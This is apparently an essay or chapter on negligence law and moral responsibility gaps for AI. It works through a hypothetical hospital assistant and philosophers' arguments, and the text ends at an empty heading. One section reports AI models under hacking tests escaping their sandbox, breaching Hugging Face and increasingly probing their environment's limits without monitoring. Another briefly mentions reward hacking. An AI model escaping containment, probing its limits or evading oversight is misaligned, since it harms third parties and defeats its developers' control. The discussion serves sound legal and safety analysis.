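The clinicians' 5,000 conversations had only a 9.5% chance of including a bad answer, so their clean result was weak evidence that the assistant was safe. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. With 5,000 tests, 3/n is 0.06%, which would allow 120 bad answers a month, though the true number was four.

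To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the deployer would have needed about 150,000 test conversations, which would have cost $750,000 at $5 each. If the deployer could then have repaired the fault completely before release at no further cost, the test would have averted 95% of the $96,000 in expected harm, or about $91,000 in the first year. The test would have cost about eight times as much as it saved, so under the Hand test the deployer was not negligent in omitting it.

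Even the test that the deployer ran looks like poor value on this basis. It cost $25,000, and a 9.5% chance of averting $96,000 in harm is worth about $9,000. The deployer still had good reason to run it, because it could have revealed faults more common than this one. A larger test could also have revealed other faults, and a full calculation would include the value of finding them.

The result also depends on scale, because a fault hurts more people when more people use the assistant, while the cost of finding it stays the same. If the deployer had sold the same assistant to nine hospital groups of this size, the larger test would have averted about $820,000 in harm in the first year, more than its cost of $750,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore owe them far more testing than a small company owes its few customers, even if their models are equally reliable.

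A cheaper precaution would reverse the verdict at the original scale. Suppose that for $20,000 a year the deployer could have added a program that detects when a patient mentions stopping a medicine and displays a fixed message telling them to keep taking it until they have spoken to a doctor or pharmacist. If this prevented only half of the injuries, it would avert $48,000 of harm a year. The deployer could have foreseen the problem, so leaving the message out would have been negligent. The standing warning is a poor substitute, because patients see it whatever they ask about and may soon stop reading it. More targeted tests might also have found the fault for much less than $750,000.

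These calculations use rates that nobody knew on the day of release. A cautious deployer might have assumed the worst rate consistent with its clean test, 120 bad answers a month. If one in 1,000 of those led to a $2 million injury, the expected harm would be $2.88 million a year, and further testing would have seemed well worth its cost. So the deployer arguably should have tested for longer. But a second batch of 5,000 conversations would again have had only a 9.5% chance of including the fault, so the patient would struggle to show that skipping it made any difference.

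Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, doubts that the Hand test works well for AI in its usual form. Nobody can say what it would cost to make a model with billions of parameters behave well in every unusual situation, so the burden B has no clear value. Courts may then reason in hindsight that because an accident happened, someone must have skipped a precaution. This problem is serious when the question is whether a company made its model safe enough in general, but much less serious when the question is about one precaution, such as the message about stopping medicines, because a company can find out what that would cost.

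The balance changes again after release. Htin argues that developers have a continuing duty to update their models as people discover new faults, partly because a software update is much cheaper than recalling cars. A single doctor's report of a bad answer from the assistant reveals a fault that would have taken 150,000 test conversations to find in advance. If the deployer ignored such a report, it would be hard to say that nobody was at fault for the next injury.

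Injured patients may have trouble proving carelessness, since the deployer holds the model and the test records. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, Ramakrishnan would let a claimant take the case to a jury without more evidence of carelessness. Hilbert and Htin would, in some cases, require the company to show that it took adequate care. These proposals make carelessness easier to establish in court, but someone judging the case still has to look for the missing precaution.

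### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI was trying to measure what its models could do to decide which safeguards they needed before release. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described the kind of failure in OpenAI's disclosure as "not negligence." But OpenAI's fuller account, published in August, makes it hard to conclude that nobody was at fault.

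OpenAI had run the test without several of the safeguards in its public products. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had not used the classifiers, programs that stop models from pursuing dangerous hacking. It had a reason to leave out these safeguards, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not stop a model from showing what it can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It did not do so in these tests.

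OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company had been improving its monitoring after the incident, so the version available in July might have done less well. Later experiments showed that the models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Under the Hand test, monitoring looks like a modest burden because OpenAI had already built the tools and was using them elsewhere.

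OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The company made repairs and resumed testing, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened.

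On the same day in August, OpenAI described the missed warnings in two slightly different ways. It conceded in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the public summary that they "should have". The second wording is much closer to the definition of negligence, because "could have" means only that the company had an opportunity. However, both sentences include the words "with the benefit of hindsight", and neither is an admission of legal fault.

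OpenAI had isolated the test environment and checked the isolation beforehand, which counts in its favour. Probably nobody at the company foresaw a break-in at Hugging Face in particular. But some staff had seen agents go beyond their permitted environment weeks earlier, so a moderately specific description of the risk, "agents under test may get out", matched something that had already happened. OpenAI's training may also have contributed. The company found that models had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

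Hilbert uses the incident as an example of a human goal leading a model to an unexpected means. But OpenAI found that the intrusion did not improve the models' scores, so it did not serve the company's goal, which makes it even odder to say that OpenAI intended it. A better criticism is that OpenAI was negligent because it tested models for a dangerous ability with less supervision than it had available, and continued after warnings. That charge may or may not succeed in court. Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed the company, and Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in this position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

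### Blaming the nearest person

An investigator determined to find human fault can also blame the wrong person. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June are easy to blame, because they had a chance to stop the test but let it continue. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like theirs a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person closest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the organisation that designed it.

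Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. A safety driver was in the car to take over if anything went wrong, but was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

The driver was partly to blame, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and they trust machines too readily. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route. Relying on a bored person to catch rare errors is a design decision by the company, and an investigator should examine it along with the others.

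Companies benefit when the search for fault stops at the operator. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. Rane reports that the argument did not persuade the jury. Sometimes people will blame the operator for either choice. Htin describes social workers who use software to help make child welfare decisions. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

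The control and knowledge conditions also apply to the nearest person. To be responsible, that person must have been able to tell that something was wrong and had the power to stop it. The clinicians who graded the deployer's 5,000 test conversations probably never saw a bad answer. The patient had seen a warning to ask a doctor, but had also heard from an assistant the hospital supplied that stopping the drug was fine.

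The staff on call at OpenAI saw an alert, and presumably someone on duty could have stopped the test. It is harder to judge what they could reasonably have concluded from the alert, since a different team had seen the earlier signs. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. If the rules were unclear in June, whoever was responsible for writing them is partly to blame.

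## The responsibility gap and its critics

Suppose the deployer in the hospital case had tested the assistant for as long as any reasonable company would, and had added the program that detects when a patient mentions stopping a medicine. But the patient who had the stroke used unusual words, so the program missed them and the fixed message never appeared. Nobody intended the harm or was careless. Many people would still feel that someone ought to be to blame, and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether that feeling is justified.

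### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem. He began with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

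Machines that learn upset this arrangement, since the manufacturer can no longer specify exactly what they will do. The argument has six steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own behaviour, so its manufacturer, programmer and operator cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
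3. It would therefore be unjust to hold any of them responsible for some of the things such machines do.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility instead.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias says little to defend the fourth step. He attributes the errors to the machine itself, but he sets aside the question of whether machines are really intelligent, because he thinks the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Later writers made the step explicit.

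He gives four examples, three of which follow. A robot vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route, but it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. A lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. A robot pet tries different ways of walking, learns that galloping uses less battery power, and runs into a small child.

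The remaining example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but guarded less against false alarms, which can cause patients distress and expense. Matthias excuses the programmer, who did the best that anyone could. That seems right, but the programmer knowingly chose this balance of errors. The reason to excuse the programmer is reasonable care, which has little to do with losing control of the machine.

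Matthias also describes an accident that involves no learning. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for such accidents and that society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. He therefore needs a reason to think that learning machines create a special difficulty, and part of his reason is that their errors are unavoidable.

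### Errors that learning requires

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Matthias imagines a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts, where a week-long conference takes place on the 34th floor. The software controlling the lifts has to send some idle lifts to that floor and measure the results to learn that they should wait there. When the conference ends, it has to learn that this no longer helps. While it is learning, some people wait longer than they should.

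Suppose the software tries an unproven choice 5% of the time, and half of those choices turn out worse than the usual one. Then 2.5% of its decisions will be mistakes of this kind, even if the programmer has done everything right. Matthias calls such errors a "system feature", because the machine cannot learn without trying choices that may turn out worse. Even a mathematical proof that the lifts will eventually reach their best performance would not rule out mistakes before then.

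Matthias's argument fits the hospital's assistant less well. The assistant learned from patients' ratings before the deployer sold it, so the deployer could test the finished product. Matthias claims that the behaviour of learning machines is unpredictable in principle, but here the obstacle was the cost of a large enough test. He is more convincing when he says that people can discover what a neural network has learned only by testing it. That is still largely true, although researchers can now read some of a model's internal patterns.

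Matthias argues in a footnote that a manufacturer's knowledge of how often its machine goes wrong does not help to settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run very close to their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors.

### Autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation, has not malfunctioned, and acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

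Sparrow looks for someone to charge and rules out each candidate. The programmers built the machine to make its own decisions, so this decision was not theirs. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not choose to attack these soldiers. The machine did choose to attack them, but Sparrow finds it difficult to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths. In his view, we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that individual accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible and concludes that using them would be unethical.

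Matthias relies on the fact that people cannot predict what learning machines will do. Sparrow relies more on autonomy, meaning acting on ends that are in some sense one's own. He holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. That is doubtful even when the agent is a person. A bar owner who hires a doorman with a record of beating customers shares the blame if the doorman beats another, even though the doorman acts on his own initiative. Schulzke similarly argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that we can use the military chain of command to determine who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

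Sparrow could answer that a chain of command helps assign responsibility only if someone in it did something wrong. If every officer had good reason to trust the machine, dividing responsibility among them would not make any of them a war criminal. But his argument does little to excuse the hospital's deployer, because the assistant did not act on ends of its own in any demanding sense.

### The wish to punish

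Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, starts from the psychological claim that people who suffer harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. He cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even to their own detriment, and other studies in which they matched the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but the robots will lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers often won't deserve it either. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

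Danaher distinguishes a gap in punishment, where nobody deserves to be punished for a harm, from a gap in compensation, which lawmakers can fill with strict liability or an insurance fund. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes a common worry that people harmed by AI would have no moral right to compensation if nobody were culpable. Danaher's distinction removes much of that worry, because someone can owe money without deserving punishment. Compensating victims still leaves the gap in punishment unfilled.

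A retribution gap can also arise when someone is at fault. In Danaher's view, people deserve retributive punishment only if they intended the harm, were reckless or were grossly negligent. In the original hospital case, the deployer left out a $20,000 precaution and was probably negligent, but perhaps not grossly so. An injured patient might then have a good claim for compensation even though nobody deserves punishment.

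Danaher worries about what people will do with a frustrated desire to punish. They may pick a scapegoat, and the person nearest the machine, already in a moral crumple zone, would be an easy choice. Danaher does not object to robots or claim that anyone urgently needs to fill the gap.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that participants in the debate have conflated four different problems. The altered hospital case clearly shows two of them.

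| Gap | What is missing | Their example | In the altered hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent | Present, since everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient | Present, at least until someone investigates |
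| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI | Present only if the hospital group is a public body |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | Engineers or managers who consider only technical benefits | Absent if people looked for risks as they should |

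The patient would probably notice the moral accountability gap first. The hospital's nurses and doctors could not explain why the assistant had agreed to stopping the drug. The deployer could later explain much of this by tracing the behaviour to patients' ratings. Whether the deployer owes the patient that explanation is a question about answerability.

Suppose nobody at the three organisations thought it was their job to ask whether patients would reward agreement. That would be an active responsibility gap, but it might also be negligence. An investigator who finds negligence has often found someone to blame, which closes the culpability gap.

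Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap predates learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies already produced such gaps, because many people can contribute to a harm without any of them deserving blame. AI makes the problem worse by adding more people and making decisions harder to explain. A car crash may involve the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from thousands of other drivers, a standards agency and a traffic regulator.

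### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that anyone has shown when they occur. On his definition, a gap requires that nobody, including the machine, is responsible for what an autonomous system did, and that the system's autonomy is the reason. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. A gap can therefore exist only where nobody acted carelessly or maliciously.

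This leaves believers in the gap with the awkward task of describing conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous system.

The altered hospital case does not quite show that the assistant's autonomy creates a responsibility gap. A mechanical pill dispenser might give the wrong dose once in 50,000 uses because of a defect that careful tests missed. Nobody would be to blame, whether at the dispenser's manufacturer or the assistant's deployer, because in both cases the fault was rare and people took reasonable care to find it. The assistant's autonomy adds little to this explanation. The best reply is that engineers can take a dispenser apart and look for a worn spring, whereas they have to find most of a language model's faults by testing, so more faults will get past careful people. That makes blameless harm more common, but the accidents are still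 of the same kind.

Königs also argues that a gap would do little damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people can still be blameworthy, so they have a reason to be careful. Against Sparrow, he points out that whether a weapon spares civilians does not depend on whether anyone is responsible for its actions. He argues that saving even one life would matter more than the respect an army shows by refusing to use weapons whose actions no one is responsible for.

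Königs's reply about incentives works best when people can tell who was careless. To keep the example simple, he has one engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone. In a real company, dozens of people may share that work, and the company holds the records. An employee who expects nobody to trace a mistake has less to fear from blame than Königs's argument suggests.

Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that it makes no more sense to speak of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody than of a calamity that bothers nobody. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of "gap". Königs uses the word for a lack of responsibility, whether or not anyone should mind. He acknowledges that some philosophers use it only where holding someone responsible would be appropriate, and says that under their definition his claim would be that there are no gaps.

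Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, goes further. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his 2021 argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to human beings, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, there is still no gap, because it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, just as it would be if a storm destroyed a house.

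Danaher's argument still holds, because a mistaken demand for punishment can do harm. If people insist on punishing someone for the patient's stroke, an innocent clinician may lose a job whether or not there is a gap. The patient may also want an explanation from the people who supplied the assistant, and that demand is reasonable even if nobody deserves blame. So someone can deny that there is a gap and still see a problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends the more cautious position that AI does not necessarily create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

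### Did the people have control after all?

Other critics think Matthias and Sparrow ruled out human control too quickly. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander had control, because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon. The deployer likewise chose to release the assistant.

That shows they had some influence over what happened, but blame requires more. The driver with epilepsy was to blame for knowingly taking a risk. A healthy driver who had a first seizure at the wheel would also have chosen to start the car, but would not be to blame. *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era?* (2022) says more generally that deciding to risk a bad outcome may not be enough for moral responsibility if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless.

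One could also say that people at the deployer caused the stroke unintentionally, just as John broke Mary's arm without meaning to. Nobody thinks the treadmill acted in John's place, and on this view the assistant is simply a more complicated treadmill. This description makes clear that human beings acted, but it does not show that they were to blame, since John and the deployer may both have a good excuse.

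### Many hands

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposed AI responsibility gap is really one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any individual responsible. The other is whether a group, such as a company, can be responsible as a group.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates both. Different teams at OpenAI had seen different warning signs, so an individual employee might have an excuse that the company lacks. *Find the Gap* adds that people in large organisations are often cut off from the people their work may harm. For example, an engineer who decides how much weight to give patients' ratings may never meet a patient.

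Logicians have studied many hands with a precise definition of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person had an action available that would certainly have prevented it. In symbols, agent i is responsible if the outcome was bad and

∃ aᵢ ∀ a₋ᵢ : outcome(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is not bad

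Here aᵢ is an action open to agent i, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else. The formula means that agent i had at least one action that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no agent meets this condition.

Suppose three managers at the hospital group, Ana, Ben and Chloe, vote on whether to buy an assistant that will turn out to be dangerous. Two yes votes are enough to approve it. In a secret ballot, none of them can guarantee rejection, because the other two might both vote yes. If they vote openly in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, each knows the earlier votes, and a later voter may be able to block the purchase. Four of the eight possible combinations of votes approve the assistant.

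| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Who could have guaranteed rejection in a secret ballot? | Who could have guaranteed it in an open vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody | Nobody |
| Yes, yes, no | Nobody | Nobody |
| Yes, no, yes | Nobody | Chloe |
| No, yes, yes | Nobody | Ben and Chloe |

Voting in order therefore reduces the number of gaps from four to two. Two remain because Ben cannot guarantee rejection once Ana has voted yes, and if he also votes yes, Chloe's vote no longer matters. But Ben could have prevented the gap by voting no, which would have left the decision to Chloe and made her responsible for any approval. So Ben has what Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. Ana has it too, since she could also have prevented the gap by voting no.

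Companies can remove gaps by changing the rules. If any one manager can veto the purchase, each of them could have prevented it, so an approval leaves no gap. But then all three are responsible, and each can blame the other two. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility. Letting Ana decide alone would avoid gaps and diffusion, but it would make her a dictator.

In 2018, Braham and van Hees proved a related result that applies when several people judge an option by several criteria and combine their judgements. Suppose Ana thinks the assistant is inaccurate, Ben thinks it is insecure, and Chloe thinks it is too expensive, but each is satisfied on the other two criteria. All three would reject it. Yet if they vote on one criterion at a time, they approve it, because two of the three are satisfied on each.

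Braham and van Hees showed that procedures of this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome, only if one person makes the group's decision. Because guarantees are almost impossible in such a setting, they used a looser test of responsibility than the one in the table, asking whether people had failed to take the most effective action against the outcome.

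The theorem shows that, in some kinds of group decision, an organisation can always have one clear person to blame only by giving that person all the power. An organisation can still avoid gaps without being a dictatorship. The managers' veto does so on Jiang and Naumov's definition, and they say that many less trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion.

The formal definition implies that there is no responsibility gap in the hospital case, because any one of four parties could have prevented a stroke caused by following the assistant's advice. The developer could have refused to supply the model, the deployer could have kept the assistant off the market, the hospital group could have declined to offer it, and the patient could have kept taking the blood thinner. By this definition, even the patient is responsible. The definition leaves out what each of them knew and whether they had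 good reason to act as they did.

The problem of many hands cannot be the whole explanation either. Even if the engineer who builds and operates a vehicle alone looks carefully for risks and takes every reasonable precaution, the vehicle might still injure someone through a fault she could not have been expected to find. Nobody would then be to blame, although only one person was involved. Llorca Albareda's reduction fits the confusion at OpenAI better than it fits a rare fault that escapes a careful search.

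### The premise that carries the dispute

Most of the debate is about Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires enough control. His critics disagree with him about how much control is enough and what it must be control over, though few of them think a company can predict every reply its model will give.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about what makes people responsible. On one view, facts such as control and knowledge make a person responsible, and resentment at best tracks those facts. On the other, which comes from Strawson, the practices of resenting and blaming make a person responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who holds the second view and also believes the gap exists.

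If responsibility depends on our blaming practices, evidence about whom people actually blame becomes relevant. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh in which ordinary people spread responsibility across humans and AI. But a majority can blame someone unfairly. Oimann and Tollon point out that young children would not become morally responsible just because most adults began to treat them that way. Philosophers who follow Strawson therefore ask whether resentment is fitting. That is hard to answer without considering what the person knew and could have done, so knowledge and control matter on this view as well.

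Matthias sets the standard for control too high when he dismisses statistics. A bus company does not know which of its buses will have a brake failure next year, but it can know roughly how many will. If it could cheaply have halved that number and did not bother, passengers can fairly blame it for the next crash. The company controlled the size of the risk, and that is often enough for blame.

In the hospital case, then, the deployer can be to blame for a patient's stroke even if it did not foresee that this particular patient would have one. If it ran an unjustified risk, it is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. Nor is there blame to assign if it took every reasonable precaution, for the same reason that the technician who lost a vehicle in a Martian sandstorm was not to blame.

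A narrower version of Matthias's conclusion therefore still holds. Learning machines will sometimes injure people even though everyone responsible for them took reasonable care, and this may happen often because the machines' faults are hard to find. No human deserves blame for those injuries. Whether the machine could deserve blame depends on the fourth step of his argument, which Matthias barely defended.

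## Whether the model itself can be responsible

Matthias may well be right that the hospital's assistant cannot be responsible for the stroke, but the claim needs an argument. Unlike a treadmill or a dog, the assistant can state the rule that patients should not stop a blood thinner without asking a doctor, and give the medical reason for it. It can also write an apology if someone shows it the bad answer.

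Whether an AI model can be a responsible agent depends on what "the model" refers to and what a responsible agent needs. Philosophers have proposed several requirements: the ability to respond to reasons, commitments of one's own, being a fitting target of resentment, and being open to punishment or correction.

### Three things called "the model"

| Candidate | In the hospital case | Difficulty in holding it responsible |
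|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The file of numbers that training produced | It does nothing until a computer runs it, and further training turns it into a different file |
| Running copy | The process that answered this patient | It ended with the conversation |
| Product | The parameters together with the deployer's instructions, settings and standing warning | The deployer chose most of it and can change it |

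A pharmacist who gives bad advice is the same person who can later explain it and do better. An AI assistant may lack this continuity. Unless the deployer has given it a memory, a later copy that apologises to the patient has no record of the bad answer except the transcript, which a stranger could also read. If the deployer retrains the assistant, the better advice comes from a different model file from the one that produced the bad answer.

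*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) avoids some of this trouble by focusing on long-running agents that remember past interactions, rather than the models underneath them. Such an agent is a better candidate for responsibility than anything in the table, because one lasting entity acts, remembers and faces the consequences.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this kind in a 1998 book. They hold that people are responsible for an act if it came from a process that is their own and that responds moderately well to reasons. The process must enable them to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand, and to act on those reasons, though they need not always do so. A man who knows he should stay sober and drinks anyway is still responsible if some stronger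 reason would have stopped him.

An investigator could test the assistant by changing one fact at a time. In every version, a patient wants to stop taking a blood thinner. In one the patient is just tired of the pills, in another the patient has been bleeding heavily, and in a third a surgeon has told the patient to stop before an operation. Good advice differs in these cases, but it should not change only because the patient sounds more fed up.

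The assistant might do quite well. It gives a bad answer in one of every 50,000 conversations. Suppose 50 of the 50,000, including the bad one, are about stopping a drug that the patient needs. The assistant then gets 49 out of 50 right. We would say that a pharmacist with that record could recognise the reason and act on it.

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's responses to form an understandable pattern, to exclude agents whose responses change for no reason. Research on real models makes the pattern in models' responses look stranger. Schreiber and Goldstein's model learned to write insecure code and then wrote something violent in a sentence about a disloyal friend, although a security hole is no reason for violence. People are inconsistent too, but an accountant who is honest at work and cheats at cards can usually say why he thinks cards are different.

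Training on insecure code presented as teaching material had no such effect. That counts in the model's favour, since it suggests some sensitivity to the code's purpose, which is morally relevant. But this sensitivity appeared in how training changed the model, which doesn't show that the model considered the purpose and decided accordingly.

The requirement that the process be the agent's own is harder to meet. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of other people's praise and blame. A model can easily write that it sees itself this way, but people dispute whether the sentence would mean anything to the model.

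### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that an AI model would not be responsible for harm that nobody intended. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, holds that only an agent with commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its acts as its own. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought about a dog, whether or not anyone else interprets it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake in the way a person does. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer.

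His title refers to how a model produces text. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. Suppose only two words are possible, "keep" and "stop", with scores of 2 and 1. The probability of "keep" is

P(keep) = e^(2/T) ÷ (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The model writes "keep" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The deployer can also set the software to always pick the highest-scoring word, in which case the model always writes "keep".

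Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice. Courtenage (2023) uses the example of dice to explain why in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. People who throw dice to decide whether to do something harmful are responsible for the result because they chose to rely on the dice, whereas a machine did not choose to include a random step in its own workings.

But the draw is only a small part of what a model does. With the draw switched off, the model still has to score "keep" above "stop", and anyone who thinks models weigh reasons would look for evidence of that in the scoring. Keshet answers that the scores come from statistical patterns in text, and that a model does not understand what the words refer to. He thinks the same of models that write out their reasoning before answering. In his view, they may produce several lines of argument and pick the most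 common conclusion, but they do not recognise any of these arguments as a reason.

Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that the model has sampled. The hospital's assistant acquired its fault through reinforcement learning, so its habits reflect which of its own replies were rewarded as well as how people write. This is a little closer to how a child learns manners, but it is also how a rat learns a maze. The correction therefore weakens his description of models without showing that they understand anything.

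Functionalists object to the whole approach because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in brain cells or in silicon. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes us try to get away from the source. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This only partly answers functionalists, who also care about what happens between input and output. They can add that a neuroscientist could describe a brain as cells that fire with certain probabilities, and that nobody concludes people have no reasons just because this description doesn't mention them either.

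The functionalist still has to show that a given model has the right internal organisation. Researchers have found patterns inside models for particular ideas and types of character, but this falls far short of finding an agent that weighs considerations against each other. Keshet's opponents have not shown that the hospital's assistant is responsible, though he hasn't proved that no language model could be.

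List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that we have provisional grounds for thinking something is an agent, with real beliefs and goals, if we can't explain what it does without mentioning them. Economists explain companies in terms of beliefs and goals, and engineers increasingly explain AI systems that way too. But List does not think having goals is enough for responsibility, since many animals have goals and cannot judge right from wrong.

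### Commitments of its own

Making a promise involves more than saying the words. Someone who has promised to visit a friend can notice that they are running out of time, and can then hurry, apologise or decide that the promise was a mistake. Keshet points out that a model may generate text insisting that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and text justifying breaking them in another, with no means of reconciling the two. A developer could fix part of this problem by giving the model memory across conversations, but that would leave open whether the model has any view of its own to return to.

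One kind of evidence is whether models can describe themselves accurately. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews several studies of this. In some, models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe the tendency when asked. In another, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. They sometimes did, but very unreliably. What Jose and Stastny's model wrote about reward hacking was also a poor guide to its later behaviour.

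Fenoglio thinks no test of a model's behaviour could settle whether it can be responsible, however capable it becomes. He holds that making a commitment means having a position among people who can challenge what you say, penalise you for it and stop relying on you, and such tests can't show that a model has that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

Whether someone can make a commitment should not depend too heavily on other people's recognition. Enslaved people had the abilities that promising requires, and a society that ignored their promises wrongly refused to acknowledge those abilities. If abilities matter in that case, evidence about a model's abilities matters too, even if it is not enough by itself.

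### Resentment

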